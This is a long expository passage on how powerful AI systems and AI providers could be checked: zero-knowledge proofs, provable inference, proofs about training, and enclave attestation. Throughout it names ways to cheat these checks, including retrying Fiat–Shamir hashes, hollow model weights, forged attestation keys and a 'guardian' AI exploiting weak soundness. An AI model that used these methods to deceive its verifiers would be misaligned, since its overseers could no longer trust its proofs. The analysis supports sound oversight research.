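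Designers of real systems have to allow for such retries. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) presents a method for proving that a company ran the AI model it advertises, in which the hash determines which parts of the computation are checked. If at least half of the work were wrong, each randomly chosen part would expose the fraud with a probability of at least one half. Song wants the chance of a successful fraud to stay below 1/2⁴⁰ even if the prover makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. That takes 64 + 40 = 104 parts, and Song uses 105 from each of three pools, or 315 in all. With a less strict target and challenges from an outside source, which the prover can't retry so freely, 153 are enough. An earlier system checked only a few parts, and Song estimates that a cheat would need just 12.5 milliseconds to find a favourable hash, so that system has to get its challenges from outside.

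Soundness now depends on the hash function behaving like a source of random numbers and on limits to the prover's computing power, so the guarantee is weaker if the prover is a superintelligence. A published proof can also convince anyone who reads it, because the verifier couldn't have made it herself, whereas the record of a live conversation convinces no one else because she could have invented it.

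A hidden watcher can check a published proof, just as it can check a signature. But the company chose the statement, held the witness and computed the proof, presumably because some known party had asked for it.

### Proofs for one named reader

A prover may want to convince one party and nobody else. For example, a company might be willing to satisfy its regulator but not to give competitors certified facts about its business. In 1996 Markus Jakobsson, Kazue Sako and Russell Impagliazzo proposed *designated-verifier proofs* for such cases. The company proves a statement of the form "either I know the secret *x*, or I know the regulator's private key".

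Suppose, with the same small numbers, that the inspector's private key is 3, so her public key is 2³ = 8. The company doesn't know her private key, so it works backwards to fake that half of the proof. It picks the challenge 6 and the answer 2, which gives *t* = 18, because 18 · 8⁶ and 2² both leave a remainder of 4. For the half it can prove, it sends *t* = 9 as before. The two challenges must add up to the hash of both values of *t*. If that hash is 9, the challenge for the real half must be 9 − 6 = 3, and the company gives its usual answer, 4. Both halves pass the check, and nothing in them shows which one the company faked.

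The inspector knows that she didn't make the proof and that nobody else has her key, so she concludes that the company knows *x*. But anyone she shows the proof to must consider that she might have made it herself, by faking the company's half and answering her own half with the number 3.

An eavesdropper might have more reason to believe the proof than someone the inspector shows it to. If a guardian intercepts the message as it leaves the company's computers, before the inspector has seen it, the guardian knows she can't have written it. Stronger versions prevent this by encrypting the proof with the inspector's public key. To be the designated reader itself, a guardian would have to give the company a public key to name in the proof. It could do this under a false identity, but the company would still know it was dealing with someone.

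### Age checks

Most people are likely to encounter zero-knowledge proofs when proving their age. A customer might use a signed statement of age at a bar, but she would show the same public key in every bar, so the bars could compare records and track her visits. With a zero-knowledge proof, her phone can show that it holds a credential signed by the authority and that the birth date in it is at least eighteen years ago, without revealing the date, the key or the signature, so two visits look unrelated.

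Google publicly released its zero-knowledge proof libraries in July 2025 (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up ‘Zero-Knowledge Proof’ technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). The release built on a partnership with the German savings banks, Sparkasse, to support age checks in the European Union. The identity company World later released an open-source toolkit for mobile phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). According to Techdirt's *zero knowledge proofs*, EU member states are moving towards a centralised age-verification app by the end of 2026.

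Some people who care about privacy criticize these proofs. Barnett (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, reports that about half the US states have some age-verification law for the internet. She argues that most such laws fail to keep children out and threaten everyone's privacy, and she doesn't think better cryptography fixes them. The proofs limit what a website learns from each check but not how many websites may demand one, and a person without an accepted document cannot prove her age. The phone's owner has to take part in every check. Whether she consents freely depends on what she loses by refusing, and a law that puts much of the internet behind an age check gives her more to lose.

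### Proving what an AI model did

Proofs about AI models are much larger. A customer who sends a question to a hosted language model can't see which model answers, and Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that a provider can save money by quietly using a smaller one. The provider can remove the doubt by committing to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and proving that each reply came from them. In *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development, which is close to what a guardian might want to know.

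Proving times have fallen quickly. Proving a run of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took an early system about an hour on 128 processor cores, according to Song. It took zkGPT about 22 seconds in 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights). Pogorelec (2026) gives FlashProve's main figures in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. One commitment to the model takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) is 18.78 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as running the model normally, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

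*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), another system released in the same month, proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model for 6.4 cents, or roughly $16 per million tokens. The proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it proves. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 would reveal them completely, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

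| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds on one A100 chip | Yes | Song |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds on a CPU | Yes | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip | Yes | Pogorelec |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | No | Solberg |
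| FlashProve-Next (2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds on one RTX 6000D, checking samples only | By design, but the proof of this is unfinished | Song |

The hardware and tasks differ between rows, so the speeds aren't directly comparable. FlashProve reaches its speed by handling 24 requests at a time. It also uses only about 17 billion of its model's parameters for each token, because the model, Maverick, is a "mixture of experts" that sends each token through a small part of the network.

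Each system proves something narrower than "this model wrote this reply". Solberg points out that, by default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops.

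Both systems also base their proofs on a whole-number version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic varies with the hardware and the workload. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions in a standard test. However, for the two newer models Solberg tested, its scores on two common benchmarks stay within two percentage points of the original's. A provider who wants valid proofs has to serve customers the whole-number version.

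Song's system doesn't change the provider's ordinary arithmetic and tolerates small rounding errors, but it checks only samples. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Proving also takes so much computation that Song's plan proves only about one reply in a hundred, to keep the added computation no greater than that of serving. The replies are chosen at random after the provider has committed to all of them. This would probably catch a provider that cheats every day but might miss one that cheats rarely.

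A valid proof that a reply came from the committed weights also doesn't show the customer that producing it took a large computation. Song cites the "Hollow-LLM" attack, presented in 2026, in which a provider commits to a nominally huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, so that it takes very little computation to run. The software may also differ from the mathematics. The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, to verify its protocol, but according to Pogorelec the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

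### Proving what training produced

A guardian worried about rival superintelligences would presumably care more about training than about individual replies. Proving a whole training run still takes far too much computation to be practical for large models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. Training a language model takes a huge number of steps, each on a much bigger network.

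Their alternative is to prove facts about the finished model. The auditor first chooses what to measure, such as the model's average error in predicting the next word, or how readily it reproduces a particular text, which may show that it memorised the text in training. The developer then commits to the weights. After that, the auditor sends the test material, and the developer returns a score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. As in Schnorr's protocol, the order matters, because a developer who knew the test in advance could tune the model to pass it. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, on texts of 512 tokens. These times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. Checking took less than half a second.

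The auditor has to reveal the test material to the developer, which rules out some tests. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge. Committing first also protects a test only once, because the developer can train its next model on the questions.

A hidden guardian could not use this method in its own name, because it would have to deliver the test after the commitment, and the developer would have to use computing time to answer it. Even an open guardian would learn only about the one set of weights that the developer chose to commit. The proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model or on what data, or whether the developer has a stronger model that it never committed.

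## Which guarantees survive when one side is a superintelligence

Some guarantees behind a zero-knowledge proof hold against any opponent, while others hold only against an opponent with limited computing power. The difference hardly matters between a DNA company and its inspector, because neither can do a calculation that would take all the world's computers longer than the age of the universe. It could matter if one of them were a superintelligence, which might have far more computing power and might also know unpublished mathematical shortcuts.

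Soundness protects the verifier from a cheating prover, and zero knowledge protects the prover from a prying verifier. A designer can try to make each guarantee hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power, or only against one with limited computing power, which gives four combinations.

| Sound against | Secret from | Name | Available for every NP statement? | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
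| Any prover | Any verifier | Statistical zero-knowledge proof | Almost certainly not | Either direction, for the few statements that have one |
| Any prover | Limited verifiers | Computational zero-knowledge proof | Yes, if secure encryption exists | A guardian proving things to people |
| Limited provers | Any verifier | Statistical zero-knowledge argument | Yes, with suitable commitments | People proving things to a guardian |
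| Limited provers | Limited verifiers | Computational zero-knowledge argument | Yes, with suitable commitments | Parties of similar power |

In strict usage, a *proof* is sound against any prover and an *argument* only against a prover with limited computing power, although people often call both proofs. Secrecy is *perfect* if the simulator's conversations have exactly the same distribution as real ones, as the forger's did in Schnorr's protocol. It is *statistical* if the two distributions differ by a negligible amount, and *computational* if they may differ more but no feasible calculation could tell them apart.

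### A commitment that hides perfectly

The choice often comes down to the commitments inside the protocol. Torben Pedersen published a commitment in 1991 that hides its contents from everyone, however powerful. In the small arithmetic of remainders after division by 23, the company commits to a secret *x* by picking a random *k* from 0 to 10 and publishing

*c* = 2ˣ · 3ᵏ.

Suppose the company's secret is "yes", written as *x* = 1, and *k* is 2. Then *c* = 2 · 9 = 18. But "no", written as *x* = 0, also gives 18 if *k* is 9, because 3⁹ leaves a remainder of 18. Every possible secret has exactly one *k* that produces 18, so a guardian could list all the pairs and still not know which one the company used.

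The company could use the same fact to change its answer. Anyone who knows that 3 is 2⁸ in this arithmetic can work out that *k* = 9 turns the "yes" into a "no". In a full-size system, finding that exponent means solving the discrete logarithm problem, whose difficulty also protects a Schnorr key. The company is bound to its answer only as long as it can't solve that problem.

Encrypting the answer with a public key does the reverse. The company can never change its answer, because only one message fits the encrypted text, but a reader with enough computing power can find that message. No commitment can both hide the answer from a reader with unlimited computing power and stop a company with unlimited computing power from changing it. If two secrets fit the published value, the company can find the second and switch to it, and if only one fits, the reader can find it.

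Even modest AI systems have widened the range of secrets that people can guess. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson 2026) describes how Charles Hoskinson, who knew in advance about a paper by Anthropic, posted a hash of its title so he could later prove he had known it. Michael DeBono recovered the sixteen-word technical title by having two AI models guess candidates. He would have failed if Hoskinson had hashed the title together with a long random number.

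### People proving things to the guardian

When a company proves something to a guardian, it needs secrecy that holds even against a verifier with unlimited computing power. The secrecy must also last, because the guardian can keep a recording and analyze it decades later with better mathematics. Soundness has to hold only until the proof is complete, because a company that had to answer a challenge in 2030 can't use a method for solving discrete logarithms discovered in 2060.

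In 1988 Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau showed how to build perfect zero-knowledge arguments for every statement in NP, given commitments that hide perfectly. In Blum's protocol for proving that a network has a tour, the prover sometimes opens only the commitments along the tour. If the rest are ordinary encryptions, a guardian with unlimited computing power can decrypt them and work out the route. Pedersen commitments prevent this because they carry no information about the committed values.

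The guardian gets a weaker assurance in return, since a company that could solve discrete logarithms quickly enough could cheat. The guardian can reduce this risk by choosing the numbers itself and making them large, which doesn't harm the company's secrecy as long as the company checks that they are of the right kind. However, a guardian would most want to check a laboratory that might be building a rival superintelligence, and that laboratory is also the most likely to have an AI that can solve discrete logarithms that quickly.

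A system may leak information even if one of its components leaks none. In the standard form of SecureDNA's search, the company's random power hides each fragment perfectly from the keyservers, even if a superintelligence runs them. But the database operator receives keyed hashes, and it already holds the keyed hashes of well-known viruses. If it could solve discrete logarithms, it could work out the secret key from one of the virus hashes and then test guesses about everything the company had searched for.

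Perfect secrecy also protects only the messages. The guardian still learns the answer to its question, and it may deduce more from "no matches" than a human inspector could. It might also break into the company's computer and read the order book.

### The guardian proving things to people

Suppose instead that the guardian wants to prove to people that it searched only the records its rules allow. The prover is now the stronger party, so people need soundness that holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

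The most popular modern proofs, SNARKs, don't offer this. The name is short for "succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge", and an "argument" is a proof that is sound only against a prover with limited computing power. One reason for the limit is that SNARKs are short. If a guardian commits to a year's search log with a 256-bit hash, there are far more possible logs than the 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so many different logs must share a hash. A guardian that could find two such logs could commit to one and later show the other. Any short commitment to a large archive, or to an AI model's billions of weights, has the same weakness.

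A computational zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem. The guardian would use commitments that nobody can open to a different value, which must be at least as long as the hidden data, and people would question it live. This would give the public firm evidence about the guardian, but its secrets would be safe only from opponents with limited computing power. Those secrets are presumably records about people, who would bear the risk that a more capable AI later obtains a recording of the proof and uses it to uncover the records.

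If the data are public, someone with an ordinary computer and a source of random numbers can check an all-powerful prover's answer to any question that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if settling it would take longer than the age of the universe. Adi Shamir proved this in 1990, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The guarantee doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

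### Dice instead of a hash

A check on multiplication shows how someone weak can test someone strong, provided the strong one can't predict the test. Multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, takes a lot of work, but in 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test a claimed answer. Suppose the guardian claims that *A* times *B* is *C*. The checker picks a random column *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes much less work than the full multiplication. A wrong *C* passes at most half the time, so forty independent tests would miss it at most once in about a trillion.

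Take

- *A* = (1 2; 3 4),
- *B* = (5 6; 7 8),

with a semicolon between rows. The true product is (19 22; 43 50). If the guardian knows that *r* will be (1, 1), it can claim (20 21; 43 50) instead. Both sides of the test then come to (41, 93), and the lie passes. If *r* turns out to be (1, 0), the two sides are (19, 43) and (20, 43), and the checker catches it.

A guardian that watches everyone would presumably see any number the checker wrote down in advance, so she should throw dice after the guardian has fixed its answer. Others have to be sure that she and the guardian didn't arrange the result beforehand, so several rival groups might each contribute a number and use the sum. If they announce their numbers in turn, the last group can choose the total. They could commit to their numbers digitally first, but a guardian might help a dishonest group to cheat, so sealed paper envelopes that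 everyone opens in public would be safer.

When a Fiat–Shamir hash replaces the dice, a cheat can retry in private, but designers can allow for a great many retries with little extra work. Song's sampling system allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which the computers that run Bitcoin, at roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, could make in about a fiftieth of a second. By Song's formula, taking 168 samples from each pool instead of 104 would withstand 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take those computers around ten billion years. A superintelligence is therefore more dangerous if it finds a flaw in the hash or in how the hash is used than if it just has more computers.

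People have already found such a flaw. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a widely studied proof system becomes unsound under Fiat–Shamir, whichever hash function the designer picks. For any program, they could build another that behaves identically and then "prove" that it gave any output they liked. The interactive version of the protocol is unaffected. A guardian could exploit such a weakness if it wrote the program whose output it was proving, which is a reason for people to write the program themselves.

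Mistakes in using the method are more common. In April 2025, engineers patched a program on the Solana blockchain because its hash left out some of the data it should have covered. A forger could have used the flaw to create unlimited tokens in accounts with hidden balances, although the Solana Foundation knew of no case of this. The engineers switched the program off in June because of a second flaw.

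When people are the provers, they have less computing power to exploit retries, and the guardian can send its own challenges if it is willing to reveal itself.

### Why not both at full strength?

A few statements have proofs that are sound against any prover and secret from any verifier, however much computing power either has. One is the claim that two networks are the same except for how their points are labelled. The prover draws the network again in a fresh random order, and the verifier asks to see how it matches either the first network or the second. If the two networks differ, no prover can answer both requests. The verifier sees only a random relabelling.

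Such a proof cannot exist for every statement in NP unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. An example from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post about P versus NP on the blog Computational Complexity, helps explain this. Suppose we want to know whether Facebook has 300 users who are all friends with one another. If such a group exists, a list of the 300 names proves it, and a computer can check the list quickly. Nobody knows of short evidence that would always show that no such group exists.

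The polynomial hierarchy sorts questions by how often they switch between "there is" and "for every". The Facebook question needs only a "there is". A question about a board game may switch between the two, as in "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is another move that wins?" Most researchers believe each extra switch allows harder questions. The hierarchy would collapse if, beyond some level, extra switches added nothing.

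The argument uses the simulator that secrecy requires, the program that writes fake conversations without knowing the secret. Suppose a proof system for the claim about the 300 friends had both guarantees, but the claim was false. The simulator would still run. Because no prover could answer random challenges about a false claim, any fake conversations that passed the verifier's check would have to contain signs that they were fake, such as challenges too closely matched to the prover's first messages to be random. Someone with unlimited power could measure that departure from randomness and demonstrate it in a short exchange, which would show that *no* group of 300 friends exists. The same would hold for every other "there is no" claim of this type. Fortnow proved the main step in 1987, and Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed in the same year that the hierarchy would then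 collapse to its second level.

The reasoning needs both soundness and secrecy to hold against unlimited computing power. If soundness held only against limited provers, an unlimited one might answer challenges about a false claim, and the fakes might show no mismatch. If secrecy held only against limited observers, the fakes might show a mismatch even when the claim was true.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, so nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. If P equalled NP, the whole hierarchy would collapse, because computers could quickly find the evidence for any such claim. A verifier could then find the company's secrets without its help, so this would offer little comfort.

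All this concerns opponents with unlimited computing power, but a superintelligence would still have to run on physical computers. People might reasonably accept an argument from a guardian if they trusted the assumption behind it by a wide enough margin. Larger keys can compensate for faster computers but may not help much against better mathematics, which AI systems began to produce in 2026.

### What AI has done to the assumptions

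HAWK is a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review when an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anyone can confirm the result by running the attack and seeing whether it recovers a key, as the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026).

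The attack doesn't apply to other signature schemes, and nobody had deployed HAWK. Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. The attack matters to a guardian mainly because two years without a published attack turned out to be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic also reports gains of less than a factor of ten against Poseidon, a hash function that many zero-knowledge systems use.

In November Anthropic released a quantum attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind some of the new US cryptographic standards and most homomorphic encryption. Aaronson concludes that two of the main problems in this area are no longer hard for quantum computers, at least in theory. The attack is useless in practice. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰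 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of two standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers.

The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced jointly on 5 December are harder to assess. The companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics, not the software, of some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. Their advice to move to those standards quickly suggests that the weaknesses are in older public-key methods, such as RSA or elliptic curves, but they don't confirm this.

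If elliptic curves proved weak, a Pedersen commitment built on them would stop binding and many SNARKs would become forgeable. Commitments people had already made would still hide their secrets perfectly. Such a weakness would therefore do much more harm to people who rely on a guardian's proofs than to people who have proved things to it. The announcement also illustrates why the weaker side can't judge an assumption by whether anyone has published an attack: the stronger side may have found one and kept quiet.

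Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) denies that the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. She recommends choosing key sizes large enough to allow for AI improving the attacks. She helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, but she also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October was a more dramatic mathematical result. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis held that every method of solving it needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. OpenAI's AI found a method that needs fewer, and Anthropic presented its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on the hypothesis and have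 lost that support, although they may still be true.

The refutation leaves P versus NP open, and Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as the travelling salesman. The algorithm also has no practical use, because it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. For comparison, the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

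Even so, researchers soon used the idea to attack cryptography. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak news item by kjfriedo, reports that a group in Bochum posted a method for elliptic-curve discrete logarithms whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT derive a similar attack on structured lattices. That attack helps only at sizes so large that the paper doesn't give one at which it would overtake existing attacks. For now, neither result makes a real key easier to break, but they remove a reason to think that no faster method could exist.

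An attacker may not need to break the assumption that a cryptographic design rests on. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, used AI agents to look for faults in published cryptography and found eight designs that fail to do what their designers claimed. One was a commitment that its maker could open to any message. In every case the underlying assumption was intact, and the fault was in what the designers had built on it. People could search a guardian's proof system for such faults before relying on it, but they would need an AI that the guardian doesn't control.

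## Secure enclaves and remote attestation

Instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof, the DNA company could run the agreed screening program in a secure enclave, which is a protected region of a processor. The processor would then sign a statement identifying the program. This takes far less computing than a proof, but the inspector has to trust the chip, its manufacturer and anyone who has had access to it.

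On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read everything in memory. A processor with a secure enclave encrypts the enclave's memory, so the cloud provider's staff should see only scrambled data. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell such chips, mainly for cloud computing. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes this as separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chipmaker secures it and the customer controls the data.

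Intel's older system, SGX, protects part of a single application. Its newer one, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), as does AMD's SEV-SNP. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next generation of server processors but will support existing machines into the early 2030s. The move to virtual machines has a drawback for an inspector, because they contain much more code that she has to trust.

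### How a distant chip identifies its program

Remote attestation is how a chip shows someone elsewhere what it is running. Suppose the inspector's hazard list is confidential, and she won't release it until she knows that only the agreed program can read it. In simplified form, the two sides proceed as follows.

1. The inspector sends the company's machine a fresh random number *n*.
2. The company loads the agreed program, and the chip hashes the code. The resulting hash, *h*, is called the measurement.
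3. The program creates a pair of keys inside the enclave. The private key stays there, and the public key, *u*, goes into the report.
4. The chip signs *h*, *n* and *u* together, using a private key of its own. The manufacturer has already signed a certificate for the matching public key.
5. The inspector checks both signatures and confirms that *n* is the number she sent.
6. She compiles the program's published source code, hashes the result and compares it with *h*.
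7. If everything matches, she encrypts the hazard list with *u* and sends it. The program screens the orders and signs its answer with the private key that matches *u*.

The random number stops the company from sending an old report after changing the program. The certificate stops it from inventing a key and signing anything it likes. The enclave's public key stops anyone from showing the inspector a genuine report and then collecting the list on a different machine.

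This last protection is hard to get right. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection in attested TLS, a protocol designed for this purpose. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), none of them stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, so a client could verify a legitimate server and still encrypt its data to a malicious one. The flaw affects the system Meta uses for private processing in WhatsApp.

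Comparing the measurement with published code also works only if everyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same program (a reproducible build). *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) reports that Intel publishes its TDX software with extensive documentation and reproducible builds, whereas AMD's published firmware lacked even basic documentation. If the source code is missing, the inspector can recognise a program by its hash without knowing what it does.

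The same paper explains that attestation can establish who made the enclave, whether anyone has altered its software, and some of its settings, but even a perfect match can't reveal a flaw or backdoor that was there from the start. Reviewers can look for one in published software, but the paper finds no scalable way to confirm that a chip matches its design. A genuine chip running flawless code will also return "no matches" if the company has left the dangerous order out of the book.

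### The owner, the manufacturer and the verifier

The machine's owner carries out most of the steps. It has to buy a suitable machine, install the agreed code, load the data and pass on the report, and it can end the check by switching the machine off. The manufacturer has to certify the chip's key and withdraw the certificate if the key leaks. It does this for all its customers at once and doesn't need to know about any particular check.

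The verifier normally has to be able to request a report, because the verifier supplies the random number used in it. An owner could do without a known verifier by using a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the day's lottery draw, and publishing the report for anyone to check.

A signed report is evidence for anyone who obtains it, unlike the record of a Schnorr conversation, which anyone can forge. A hidden guardian that intercepted the inspector's exchange could therefore check which program the company was running, and would also learn the answer if the company had not encrypted it. But, as with a zero-knowledge proof, it would get answers only to questions someone else had asked.

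The guardian's relation to the chip depends on where the enclave is.

| | Enclave on the company's machine | Enclave on the guardian's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Who could tamper with the chip | The company | The guardian |
| What the enclave should prevent | False answers from the company | Forbidden searches by the guardian |
| Who needs to check the report | The guardian | The public and whoever supplies the data |
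| Who has to know about the enclave | The company | Everyone who is to rely on it |

### An enclave on the watched party's machine

When the enclave is in the DNA company's own building, the company keeps its order book and the guardian receives one signed fact. Both sides need to read the program first, the guardian to check that it screens the orders and the company to check that it doesn't hide customers' names in the answer.

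Cloud customers mostly want an enclave to keep secrets from the machine's owner. Here the owner is the company being checked, which already knows the secrets, and the guardian needs to know that the company can't forge the report. Because the company has private access to the machine for as long as it wants, the check depends on how well the chip resists physical tampering.

Server chips have resisted attack poorly. In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025 and presented as a poster at the 2026 IEEE security symposium, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked enclaves with equipment costing under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave.) They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. With such a key, they could sign a report for any program, whether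 or not an enclave was running it. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics chip, by presenting another computer's attestation as their own.

The consequences were worst where many machines shared a secret. The operators of Secret, a blockchain meant to keep its contracts private, each hold the network's master key in an enclave. The researchers obtained a key from one enclave and used it to get the master key, which gave them the private data of the whole network. A guardian that gave every DNA company the same confidential hazard list would have a similar problem, since a single dishonest company could expose the list.

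### What the makers promise

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that the company's protection does not cover physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and adds that the company plans no mitigations. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

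The makers' position is reasonable for a large data centre, where guards and biometric locks keep strangers away from the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that a physical attack there would involve several people, any of whom might talk. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that its real purpose is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. She thinks it was a mistake to try to remove all need to trust the machine's host.

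None of this helps a guardian that is checking the host. A laboratory suspected of building a rival superintelligence controls its own guards and locks, and it has a much stronger motive to cheat than a cloud company with a reputation to protect.

Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. The researchers trace the weakness to a design compromise. Intel's earlier enclaves, on ordinary PCs, had stronger encryption but covered only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel weakened the encryption in the server versions to cover a terabyte. The researchers expect physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

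### Attacks and repairs in 2026

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger physical attack, which uses a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes. With the device in place, a malicious virtual machine on Intel's TDX could obtain a valid attestation report with the measurement of a trusted one, even in TDX's stricter mode. According to the researchers, as reported in The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first such attack to alter what an up-to-date TDX system does rather than only read its data. Some of the same researchers had attacked an older type of memory in 2025, and SecurityWeek reported their view then that a more advanced device might work on the newer type because the underlying problem remained.

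Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the machine. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host read protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* presents another that recovers data from AMD's protected virtual machines. A third team showed how a malicious host could infer data from machines protected by TDX. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) replies that programmers can prevent this by following the company's guidance.

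Manufacturers can often fix software flaws. In August 2026 Intel (2026) released firmware updates for several TDX vulnerabilities, some of which could have exposed protected information. An attestation report also shows whether a machine has the latest updates, so a verifier can reject machines that don't. This check doesn't protect against TEE.fail, which worked on fully updated machines.

Better hardware is coming slowly. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of its silicon, but apparently in its Versal line of reprogrammable chips and not in its server processors. The Ritual author describes research into chips that, instead of storing a key, would regenerate it from tiny physical irregularities that probing tends to destroy. That project alone should take four years, and open designs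 for a complete enclave are further off.

Some users have started to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it has custody of a particular processor. The tools for it had not shipped when the Ritual piece was written. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, relies for now on human witnesses to confirm that a particular provider controls a machine. None of the networks that published a response to the 2025 attacks said it would admit a machine based on attestation alone.

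### Good faith or a sealed room

All these remedies rely on a trusted person or institution as well as the chip. So an enclave on a DNA company's premises gives a guardian good evidence about the company only if the company acts in good faith or somebody inspects the machine.

An enclave is still useful to a company that wants to pass its inspection honestly. It can protect the customers' orders from the inspector, and the inspector's list from the company's own curious staff. It also stops someone who can change the software but can't reach the hardware, at least until the next Mior. It does little to restrain a company that has decided to deceive the guardian and can assign a technician to tamper with the hardware.

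Inspectors could seal the machine, film it, or keep it in a room that neither side can enter alone. They would first have to check that nobody had already altered it. To do this, the two sides could buy twenty identical machines, take apart nineteen chosen at random, and use the last one. If the company had altered one of the twenty, there would be only a one in twenty chance of that machine being used. If it had altered more than one, the inspectors would always open at least one of them. But they might not recognise the alteration, because a change inside a chip may be almost invisible.

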